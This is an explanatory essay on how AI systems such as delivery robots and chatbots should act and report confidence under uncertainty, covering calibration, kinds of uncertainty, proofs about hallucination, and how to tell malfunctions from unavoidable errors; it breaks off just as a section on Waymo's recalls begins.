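# How AI systems in open environments should act when they cannot be certain, and how they should tell users how sure they are

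## Background: open environments, confidence and being wrong

An AI system that works on a street, in a hospital or in open conversation will face situations its designers did not foresee, and it will often have to act before anyone can establish the right action. Designers of driverless cars, household robots and language models (the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT) must all decide what such a system should do when it cannot be certain, and what it should tell the people who depend on it. Better sensors, more data and longer checking reduce the uncertainty but do not eliminate it, so the system will sometimes be wrong. Its designers have to decide beforehand how often that is tolerable and how users will learn that an answer is uncertain.

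### Closed and open environments

A pocket calculator works in a closed environment. Its designers know every key that a user can press and can say in advance what the right output is. Chess is also closed. Nobody could write out all its positions, but the rules fix the board, the pieces and the legal moves, so the programmers' description of the game covers every position that a program can meet. *NovelGym* (2024), which presents a test environment for agents (programs that choose actions), describes a closed world as one in which the agent has every concept relevant to its task from the start.

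An open environment is one in which a system can meet situations that its builders could not list in full beforehand. Traffic law covers much of what happens on a street, but not a mattress sliding off a van. In conversation, a user can type anything. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a drone that flies well until a spider's web tangles a rotor, a bird of prey attacks from above, an updraft pushes it off course, fog hides the ground or damp air shorts the camera controller. Even if an engineer prepares for all of these problems, the next drone will meet a different one.

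Chess is a closed environment because its rules are guaranteed to stay the same, which nobody can guarantee on a street. In *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), an announcement from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, programme manager Ted Senator asked readers to imagine a chess game in which the board grows halfway through, or rooks start to move like bishops. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) adds stranger cases, such as captured pieces that return after a delay.

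The size of a change also doesn't show how much it matters. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example from Monopoly, where a player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, share a colour. Repainting Boardwalk alone in a new colour lets its owner build there at once, which changes the best strategy, while repainting both in the same new colour doesn't affect play. A program that measured how different the board looked would wrongly rank the second change as more important.

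A longer list does not solve the problem, for several reasons. The world keeps changing after the system is deployed. What counts as new also depends on the system. *NovelGym* defines an aspect of the world as novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it has experienced, so a list drawn up for one robot will not work for another. And developers who invent surprises for their own system tend to invent ones they have already thought of. DARPA's programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, therefore put a firewall between the teams that built agents and the teams that devised the surprises.

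Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, describe the difficulty as distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use. A driverless car trained on San Francisco's roads has no experience of snow. Engineers who plan to send it to Boston in winter can prepare for snow fairly easily, but shifts that nobody planned for are harder to handle.

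Holder and colleagues reserve the term "open-world AI" for agents that must themselves detect a sudden change and adapt to it quickly, with little experience. They exclude the usual practice with driverless cars, where developers collect data from the fleet and retrain the software later. But a car that must wait months for retraining must still act within seconds. Deciding how to act is a less demanding problem than adapting, and it arises in every open environment, whether or not the system can learn on the spot.

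### A robot and a chatbot

A delivery robot is carrying groceries along a pavement when its camera registers something low and grey a few metres ahead. Its image classifier, the software that sorts objects into categories, was trained on pictures of pedestrians, dogs, bicycles, bins and bags. The object is a crumpled plastic sheet, which may be lying flat or may be covering a loose paving stone. The robot can drive over it, steer round it into the cycle lane, stop, or call a human operator. Each option has a drawback. The cycle lane has cyclists in it, a stationary robot would block the way for a wheelchair user, and the operator has other robots to look after.

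The chatbot example is real. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a person's date of birth can't be worked out from other facts about them. If the model's training text did not contain the date, or contained it too rarely, the model cannot find it by reasoning, and the 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one.

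Anyone can list the possible answers to the birthday question, because they are the days of the year, but nobody could list everyone a user might ask about. With the robot, even the list of possible answers is incomplete. A closer look or a web search could resolve some of the uncertainty in both cases, but not all of it.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own answer or action being right. If the robot's classifier gives 70% to "bag", 20% to "bin" and 10% to "dog", its confidence in the answer "bag" is 70%. The robot's confidence that driving on will do no damage is a separate number, because a bag can have a brick in it and an object that isn't a bag can be harmless.

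Researchers in the field use "confidence" more loosely than this. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses it for any score, on any scale, that rises as a prediction becomes more likely to be correct. Such a score can rank answers from least to most likely to be correct, but only a probability can be compared with how often the answers are right.

That comparison is calibration, and weather forecasting supplies the classic case. A forecaster is well calibrated, on the definition that Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives, if it rains in the long run on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other figure. Take a hundred days on which the forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain. About seventy should be wet and about thirty dry. If ninety-five were wet, the forecaster was underconfident, even though rain followed the forecast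 more often than promised. For an AI system the same condition reads

P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every level of confidence *p* that the system uses: of the answers it gives at 80%, about 80% are right.

A calibrated system therefore makes mistakes at a predictable rate. If it gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and another hundred at 60%, about ten of the first hundred and forty of the second will be wrong. Users should expect these fifty errors, and a system that made hardly any would be badly calibrated. Even in twenty independent answers at 90%, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

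A single mistake is some evidence that a system was overconfident, but it does not prove it. Suppose a system states 90% confidence, and an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really right only 60% of the time. A wrong answer is four times as likely if the system is overconfident (40% against 10%), so after seeing one, the observer should raise the estimated chance of overconfidence from 10% to about 31%. A mistake is much stronger evidence when the stated confidence is near certainty. If the system states 99.9% and the alternative is that it is right 90% of the time, a wrong answer is a hundred times as likely under the alternative, and the observer's estimate should rise from 10% to about 92%. People who judge a system by a single failure therefore need to know what confidence it stated.

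A probability near 50% is also an answer. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver put the two candidates at 50-50, and some commentators thought he was giving up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) compares his forecast to the even odds that bookmakers offer on well-matched teams, which are roughly the bookmakers' best estimate.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, so a test of confidence has to measure more than calibration. A system's calibration also applies only to a particular set of cases. Rudner and Toner stress that a model with well-calibrated confidence in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on inputs that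 differ meaningfully from those it learned from, which are the inputs an open environment supplies.

Their example is a program that reads handwritten postal codes. It must divide 100% probability among the ten digits, even when the camera shows it a squashed insect, because it has no way to express "none of the above". Adding an eleventh category does not solve this, since developers have no data that represents everything that is not a digit. The delivery robot's 70% for "bag" has the same problem, because the robot divides its probability among a list of categories that does not include plastic sheets.

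### Estimate, action and signal

When people call a system overconfident, they may be criticizing its estimate (what it is unsure of, and how unsure), its action (what it does given that estimate) or its signal (what it tells people). Each can fail without the others, and the fixes have little in common.

Suppose the company running the delivery robots lets them drive over an object only if it is at least 99% likely to be harmless, and that 60% of objects that look like this grey one are harmless. A robot that is working properly estimates a 60% chance that the object is harmless, stops, and sends its operator the message "unidentified object, 60% likely to be harmless".

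The robot's estimate could also be wrong. It might estimate 99.5%, drive on as the rule permits, and record 99.5% in its log. Its action fits the estimate and the log records the estimate correctly, but robots like this will hit many paving stones. The engineers have to fix the classifier, because changing the rule or the message wouldn't help.

Another robot correctly estimates 60% and reports that figure to its operator, but it drives on because a programmer set the threshold at 50%. The fault is in the rule for acting, so better perception would not help.

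A third robot reaches 60% confidence and correctly stops. Its only mistake is its message, "Bag on pavement. Continue?", which leaves out the uncertainty. The operator takes the object for a bag and presses yes, and the robot drives over the stone.

A robot can be damaged even when all three are in order. Of the objects it correctly rates 99.5% likely to be harmless, one in two hundred is harmful, and the robot will eventually drive over one. The damage alone does not show whether this happened or something malfunctioned, such as the camera.

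DARPA's experiments offer some evidence that a system can act well without estimating well. Agents played games or did recognition tasks, and the experimenters changed something without telling them when. Holder and colleagues report that how well agents coped did not depend directly on how accurately they detected the change. Some coped without adapting at all, because their method never relied on the detail that had changed. The tasks were mostly simulated, and detecting novelty is only one part of estimating confidence, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a system must recognise a surprise before it can cope with it.

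The three are harder to separate in a chatbot, which acts and signals in the same words, but the birthday question shows why it is worth doing. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it spread its probability over many dates and that something like a correct estimate may have existed inside it. A user who asked once saw only a date, with no sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test and train such models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model with a flawless estimate of its uncertainty scores better on average by guessing, however small its chance of being right.

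In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove that a language model which meets a certain calibration condition must generate some falsehoods about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The condition applies to the probabilities with which the model generates text after its initial training. The finished chatbot need not answer every question, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no such errors. That chatbot would be useless, but it shows that the errors depend partly on the choice to answer.

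People can also distort signals of confidence. The Weather Channel in the United States has admitted to exaggerating low chances of rain, so it might report a 5% chance as 20%. A signal can also be accurate but leave out useful information. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a program examines eye scans for retinal disease. It labels a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease and a patient with a 30% chance "probably healthy", but a doctor who saw the figures would probably order further tests only for the second patient.

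### Where the question came from

By the time Dawid published in 1982, American meteorologists were routinely issuing probability forecasts, which could be checked against a long record of wet and dry days. Dawid proved that anyone whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who updates them correctly, must expect to be well calibrated. Such forecasters expect this whether or not it is true, so their expectation is not evidence of calibration, which has to be checked against outcomes. Decision theory extended probability theory from estimates to actions by weighing each possible result by its probability and by how good or bad it would be. This is why a 30% chance of disease can justify a test, even though a 30% chance of drizzle does not justify staying at home.

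Safety engineers asked what happens when the estimate fails. Bridge designers include a margin so that a load somewhat above the assumed maximum does not bring the bridge down. Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, call on researchers to find an equivalent for AI. A related demand is that a system in trouble should lose its abilities in a controlled way. NIST, the US standards agency, asks in its risk management framework, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that systems "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary.

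AI researchers began studying open environments under that name in the 2000s. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, starts with a 2008 address by Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main scientific association, on the need to combine sensing, learning and reasoning in a complex world. Dietterich's own presidential address in 2016 discussed failures and categories that designers do not know about in advance.

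Research on how people use automation covers how a system signals its confidence to users. The evidence there is less clear because it concerns the user as much as the machine. Gil and Selman cite research in which the mere length of an explanation affected whether people believed an AI system. They also warn that numerical ranges that suit a trained analyst at a screen may not suit a spoken conversation or a decision under time pressure. A user who has learned when to trust a system, they add, may have to learn it again after an update.

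## Finding out which uncertainty can be removed

A delivery robot that has stopped in front of a grey sheet can look again, wait, call its operator or take another street. A second look is worth the time only if it could give the robot new information, so the designers need to know which uncertainty they can remove, and how. Researchers usually begin by dividing uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") would remain even for someone who fully knew the process producing the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge") comes from not fully knowing that process. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair has only aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss, while one who suspects that it has two heads also has epistemic uncertainty.

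### The standard formula

The usual formula measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A 50-50 question has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90-10 question 0.469 bits and a settled question 0. Write Y for the outcome, D for the data collected so far and J for a hidden factor that influences Y. Then

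H(Y | D) = E[H(Y | J, D)] + I(J; Y | D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the entropy that would remain, on average, once J is known, and it counts as aleatoric. The last term is the mutual information between J and Y, which is the average drop in entropy from learning J, and it counts as epistemic.

Suppose that 90% of grey sheets on streets with building works hide something harmful, compared with 10% on other streets. The robot cannot tell which kind of street it is on and treats the two as equally likely. The chance that a sheet hides something harmful is then 50%, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the operator told the robot which kind of street it was on, the chance would become 90% or 10%, and either way 0.469 bits would remain. The aleatoric part is therefore 0.469 bits and the epistemic part is 0.531 bits.

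But a robot with an arm could lift a corner of the sheet and remove the full bit of uncertainty. The 0.469 bits count as aleatoric only because the engineer chose the kind of street as the hidden factor, J. If J were what lies under the sheet, the whole bit would be epistemic.

Many researchers nevertheless define the two parts by whether data can remove them. In a much-cited 2017 paper, Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Developers act on this definition when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples. Whether that helps depends on where the examples come from.

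### When more of the same data does not help

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point with an example that can be checked by hand. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit J to 0 or 1. The world has two regions. In region 0, each label is a new fair coin flip independent of J, while in region 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, but the system has to predict a label in region 1.

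With no information about J, the best prediction is 50-50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew J would know the label, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the whole bit is epistemic. Another million labels from region 0 would leave the epistemic part at 1 bit, because those labels are coin flips. A single label from region 1 reveals J and reduces the epistemic part to 0.

Under the standard formula, all the uncertainty in this example is epistemic and none is aleatoric. But under the standard definition, epistemic uncertainty disappears with more training data. This uncertainty does not, so it would have to be aleatoric. Young concludes that nobody can accept both the formula and the definition.

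Young also considers training data that rarely include region 1, since data that never include it may seem contrived. If labels in region 1 match J 90% of the time, the result is the same 0.469 and 0.531 bits as for the two kinds of street. Ten observations from region 1 then reduce the epistemic part to below 0.01 bits. But if one training example in 10,000 comes from region 1, a developer who collects 7,800 examples still has at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty.

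An observation can create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and Y are independent fair coin flips, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before anyone reads the sensor, learning J would reveal nothing about Y, so the one bit of uncertainty about Y is entirely aleatoric. After the reading, there is still one bit of uncertainty about Y, but it is now epistemic, and J is worth finding out because it would reveal Y.

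Young therefore replaces the two classes with three, which call for different responses from a designer.

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even when the hidden factor is known | Accept it and plan for errors | Whether a gust will lift the sheet as the robot passes |
| Epistemic, sample-reducible | More data from the same source | Collect more | How slippery sheets are, for a fleet that has driven over only twenty |
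| Epistemic, mechanism-reducible | Data from a different source | Look elsewhere | What lies under sheets, for a fleet that always steers round them |

The fleet that always steers round sheets can drive a million kilometres without learning what is under them, so somebody has to lift a few. Adam Kalai's birthday may be a similar case. If nobody has published the date, a language model cannot learn it from more web pages, but asking Kalai would supply it. Developers cannot tell from a single figure for epistemic uncertainty whether their system needs more data or different data.

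Young offers a partial test in which developers measure the epistemic part of the uncertainty on a small sample of their usual data, then on a large one. If it clearly falls, the data carry some information about the hidden factor. If it doesn't, the result proves little, because the decline may be too slow to notice. The test also requires a trustworthy estimate of the epistemic part, and Young shows that a common estimate, disagreement among separately trained copies of a model, can be badly wrong.

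Calibration tests will not reveal the problem either, because a forecast of 50% is exactly right on held-out data from region 0. A tester who went to region 1 would see the same label every time and notice that something was wrong, but the first label would already have shown which label that region always has.

### Objections to the split

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the two words are used for too many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for four quantities that can all differ: the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the average entropy of a model's predictions once its internal parameters are fixed, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited data.

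One proposal is to define a system's uncertainty in terms of the decision it faces, as the loss it should expect from its best available action. That uncertainty is reducible to the extent that new data would lower the expected loss. How much is reducible depends on how serious the errors are, how the system learns and how its developers gather data.

In the grey sheet example, suppose that driving over something harmful costs £100 and stopping costs £5. At a 50% chance of harm, the robot should stop. If the operator reports that there are no building works, the chance falls to 10%, but driving on has an expected cost of £10, so the robot should still stop. The operator's answer removes more than half of the entropy but saves nothing. Lifting the sheet instead would let the robot drive on safely half the time, saving £2.50 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

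Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that mutual information computed from a model's own probabilities is only an estimate of how much further data would help. In their tests, the estimate could be far off when data were scarce, even for very simple models that were certain to find the truth given unlimited data. The estimate is still useful, because in their experiments choosing the next training examples by mutual information produced more accurate models than choosing them by total entropy.

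The definitions also contradict one another. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a case much like Young's hidden bit, in which a learner is left with two possible models, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure it by how strongly the remaining models disagree, but close to its minimum for those who measure it by how many models remain. Researchers also disagree about what counts as "irreducible". If an engineer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains no matter how much data the engineer collects. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line fits better, while others don't because a curve would fit better.

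Kirchhof and colleagues think that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits chatbots least of all. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric, meaning irreducible, because the question does not determine a date, but the chatbot can ask which country the user means. They cite research that found such ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. They also cite two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the labels merely record which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Current methods also do not separate the two kinds well. In experiments from 2024 that Kirchhof and colleagues report, estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

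Defenders of the split can answer some of these objections. The correlations are evidence against the estimators, and two quantities can be distinct even if nobody can measure them separately well. Defenders can also reply to Young that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data, not necessarily by more of the same kind. Young agrees that this removes the contradiction, but replies that reducibility then depends on which means of reducing uncertainty are allowed, and that developers build their tools on the narrower reading. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves would keep the terms as shorthand and for choosing training data, as long as authors define them.

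These replies preserve the distinction only if someone specifies the hidden factor and the means of finding out about it. A designer who has specified both hardly needs the two labels. The designer need only list what the system could do before acting, such as looking again, searching, asking or waiting, and estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each.

### Must a system with a wide scope sometimes be wrong?

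Some uncertainty will remain after everything on that list. Several writers have tried to determine mathematically whether this means that a system that handles a wide range of situations must make mistakes.

The broadest attempt comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, starts from a familiar contrast. A pocket calculator is reliable within a narrow domain, while a language model such as GPT-4 handles almost anything and sometimes gets it wrong. Floridi conjectures that no design escapes this trade-off, and states it as an inequality:

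C × S ≤ k

C is certainty, defined as 1 minus the system's highest error probability on any single input. S is scope, defined as the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. The constant k is the same for every system and lies between 0 and 1.

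The conjecture is much weaker than it looks because certainty, C, depends only on the worst input. A system that always fails on one question and answers a billion others correctly has a certainty of 0, the same as a system that is always wrong. We therefore can't infer anything about how often a system errs from an inequality about C.

Scope, as defined, does not measure breadth. A program of a few dozen characters can list every possible text of up to a million characters, so this enormous set of inputs has very low complexity. A list of a thousand random 20-digit numbers has far higher complexity, since no program much shorter than the list can produce it. Floridi is therefore wrong to infer high complexity from the size and variety of GPT-4's input and output sets.

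The limit on k causes a more basic problem. Immediato (2025) points out in *No Universal Hyperbola* that on one standard version of Kolmogorov complexity, every description takes at least 1 bit, so S is at least 2. For any system with a certainty of one half or more, the product of certainty and S is then at least 1, which is above k. A calculator that is always right has a product of at least 2, so it violates the inequality it was meant to illustrate.

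Raising k would not help. Immediato also describes a system that looks up the right output for each input in a finite table. The system's certainty is 1, and its designer can make the set of outputs as complex as desired, so the product can exceed any value of k.

Floridi could answer that the conjecture covers only "sufficiently expressive" systems, by which he means systems of practical and theoretical interest, not trivial devices with very restricted domains. That might exclude both the calculator and the table, but Immediato replies that it would also exclude the finite systems that motivated the conjecture. Nobody can test the conjecture without a definition of "sufficiently expressive", and a definition that excluded every reliable system would make the conjecture circular.

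The inequality fails as published, but the observation behind it may still be sound. Floridi presented it as a conjecture, invited refutations and suspected that it would turn out to be an empirical regularity. In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), Immediato also called the intuition compelling but objected that the formal version could not guide practice. One of Floridi's recommendations is to surround a small verified core, such as a braking controller, with less certain components, such as camera software. This is reasonable engineering whether or not any such law exists. Under his definitions, "I don't know" counts as an error unless the specification names it as the right output for that input.

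### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns a much narrower class of systems, and it holds. It applies to a language model that generates text without a prompt, after training on documents that contain no errors and at most one fact each. The facts are arbitrary, like birthdays or what somebody had for lunch, so that no rule connects them. False statements of the same type vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%,

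rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

Facts seen exactly once matter because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 30 belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 30%. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear once estimates how much of future text will state facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must generate unseen statements about that often. Nearly all such statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false.

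"Calibrated" here means that the model generates statements about as often as they occur in real text. A chatbot that gives each day of the year a 1-in-365 chance of being Kalai's birthday is calibrated in the usual sense and has stated nothing false, so the proof does not show that reporting confidence honestly causes errors.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound is nearly as high as it can be, because a simple program that mixes memorised facts with random unseen statements is almost calibrated and has an error rate no higher than the share of facts seen once. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn its rules. It probably does not apply to the titles of books and articles either, because they tend to appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

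Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that are asked questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With 100 million training examples, the result's correction terms lower that figure by only about two percentage points.

A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it can't be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it doesn't generate text in the proportions found in its training data, so it isn't calibrated. They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained just to imitate text. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer.

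*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what language models know about people, places and other entities. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and gave false answers to 30%, while Gemma declined only 2.5% and gave false answers to 58.7%. The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but on this test Llama declined more often than Gemma without giving fewer correct answers. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which limits their usefulness.

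### Systems that always answer

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argue that some systems will give wrong answers even to problems with computable answers. Their result covers any program that always answers, accepts every equivalent wording of a problem and sets no limit on the length of a question. They prove that such a program must give infinitely many wrong answers on certain collections of simple problems, however much memory and time it has. The paradox is that some specialised program can answer all of the same problems correctly if each comes in only one fixed wording.

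In one of their examples, a patient needs a fixed total dose from two treatments, each with its own rate, in the shortest possible time. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second and a total dose of 1, the fastest option is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the two rates are equal, any division of the dose takes the same time.

The difficulty arises because a question can describe a number in different ways. It may give a rate as "1/2", or as a program that prints the digits one by one. If the digits of both rates agree so far, the system cannot know whether they will ever differ, but a system that always answers must choose at some point. A hostile questioner can exploit this by putting a copy of the system's code into the program that prints the digits. Roughly, the program waits until the copy has chosen a treatment, then prints a digit that makes the other treatment faster.

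The questions that Bastounis and colleagues construct this way are slightly longer than the system's own program, by about 3,300 characters if the code is in MATLAB. For a large language model, such a question would be many gigabytes long. The researchers note that systems could also fail on shorter questions, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often a system will err on questions people actually ask.

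They also prove that no checking program, even a randomized one, can detect these errors with a probability above one half on every input. They conclude that an AI system cannot be "almost sure", which is true of a guarantee that has to hold for every possible question. A system can still be right on 95% of the questions it receives and say so, which is all that calibration requires.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for the same problems, there is a program that accepts every wording, works for a set number of minutes and then gives either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". In the treatment example, it compares the digits of the rates until they differ. Given enough time, it solves every problem that has a single right answer. It needs the time limit because it would compare digits forever if the rates were equal. No program could identify in advance all the questions on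 which it should give up.

A robot on a pavement cannot avoid the problem in the same way, because stopping is also an action and can block somebody's path. If the sheet is harmless, stopping was a mistake, though perhaps a minor one.

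## Telling a malfunction from an unavoidable error

Suppose three delivery robots each drive over a grey plastic sheet and break a wheel on a paving stone underneath. The damage is the same, but the company may need to respond differently to each case.

A system malfunctions when a hardware fault or software error makes it depart from what its engineers specified. For example, one robot had a loose camera cable, so its software was analysing a picture of empty pavement taken ten seconds earlier.

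Another robot had no fault, but like the overconfident robot described earlier, it put the chance that the object was harmless at 99.5% instead of 60%. This is a functional insufficiency, which means the system worked as designed, but its specification or performance was not good enough for the situation.

The last robot's estimate of 99.5% was correct. At the earlier costs of £100 for a collision and £5 for stopping, driving on was the right decision because its expected cost was 50p. The damage was an unavoidable error, which is a bad outcome of the best decision on the available evidence.

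| Source of the bad outcome | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Did the system depart from its specification? | Repair the part or the code |
| Functional insufficiency | Would a better design have chosen better on the same evidence? | Redesign the system, or use it in fewer situations |
| Unavoidable error | Was the choice the best available, and the outcome bad luck? | Accept a rate of such errors and disclose it |

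Treating an unavoidable error as a malfunction can cost more than the error itself. Suppose the company responds to the unlucky accident by making its robots stop for every object they rate 99.5% likely to be harmless. Over 200 such objects, it would spend £1,000 on stops to avoid one £100 collision. If a robot has a loose cable, however, the operator should take it off the street at once, which is one reason a system should report faults separately from uncertainty.

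Two of the tests depend on how their terms are defined. Every avoidable accident departs from a specification that requires only that the system "drive safely", while no error in the code can depart from a specification that merely describes what the code does. In the other test, "the same evidence" should include whatever the system could have obtained in time and at a reasonable cost, such as a second look, an operator's answer or the picture from a better camera. Otherwise, a company could fit its robots with cheap cameras and then argue that no design could have done better with such blurred pictures.

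### Where the car standards draw the line

According to *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), safety engineers used to worry mainly about malfunctions, either random hardware failures or design faults such as software bugs. They worked out how each component could fail and how the failure would spread through the rest of the system.

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2011 and revised in 2018, applies this approach to road vehicles. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the injury. They must take stricter precautions against events with worse ratings.

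But a car can be dangerous when nothing in it has failed. Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers can cause spurious radar reflections. A car with automatic emergency braking might treat such a reflection as an obstacle and brake hard on an empty road. Replacing the radar with a new one of the same model would not prevent this.

*Road vehicles* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards caused by insufficient specifications, such as a rule that omits a case, and by insufficient performance, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian in fog. It excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, as well as cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. It does include misuse that designers could reasonably foresee and hazards that arise when a remote helper influences the car's decisions.

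Engineers who use the standard look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Examples are the manhole cover and low sun that causes lens flare. A car can have an insufficiency for years without anyone noticing if the triggering condition has not come up.

They also sort situations into four areas, by whether the engineers know about a situation and whether the system is safe in it. For the delivery robot, a paper bag on dry pavement may be known and safe, while a plastic sheet near building works is known and unsafe. The company can deal with the sheet by improving the robot or by keeping it away from building works. Situations that nobody has thought of can also be safe or unsafe. Engineers find the unsafe ones by testing the robots and watching them in use, and can then deal with those situations in the same two ways.

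Designers will never find every case a system must handle in an open environment, so there will be gaps between what they intend and what they specify. Rueß and Burton point out that some gaps arise because the system takes over decisions that people used to make by intuition or ethical judgement, and designers may be unable to write that judgement down as rules.

Both standards require that a car be free of *unreasonable* risk, not that it never cause harm. This allows for unavoidable errors, but leaves engineers and regulators to argue about what is reasonable.

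### Counting errors

One accident seldom reveals its source, but a record of many decisions can help. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 decisions at 99% confidence. If that figure is calibrated and the errors are independent of one another, about 10 decisions will be wrong. The number varies by chance, but it will lie between 4 and 16 in about 96% of such batches. The probability of at least 25 errors is

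P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000042

where the sum runs from k = 25 to k = 1000, and C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k decisions go wrong. That is about 1 in 24,000. An engineer who checks a single batch and finds 25 errors should conclude that something is wrong. A company that checks 1,000 batches a day should expect to see such a batch every 24 days or so even if nothing is wrong.

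The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the decisions come in groups of five, because five robots pass each object, and the five are always right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is still 10, but five bad groups out of 200 are now enough to produce 25 errors. The probability of at least five bad groups is about 5%.

Even a convincing excess of errors shows only that 99% was too high for those decisions. The cause could be a faulty camera, overconfidence from the start, or a change in the environment, such as a season of roadworks. To find out which, engineers can look at where and when the errors occur. If most come from one robot, they should inspect its hardware. If errors rise across the fleet on the day of a software release, the release is the most likely cause, and if they rise in only one district, something there has probably changed.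 Engineers can also send a robot they know works properly past the same object. If it makes the same mistake, a hardware fault in the original robot is an unlikely explanation.

A normal error count doesn't rule out a malfunction. If the true error rate is 1.5% instead of 1%, about two-thirds of batches will still contain 16 errors or fewer. Counting errors also won't detect a poorly designed system whose stated confidence is accurate. A robot that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time will pass the check, even if a better camera would make it right 95% of the time.

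### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, issued several recalls in 2025 and 2026. The recalls are good cases for trying out the three tests because Waymo had to describe publicly what its cars did wrong.

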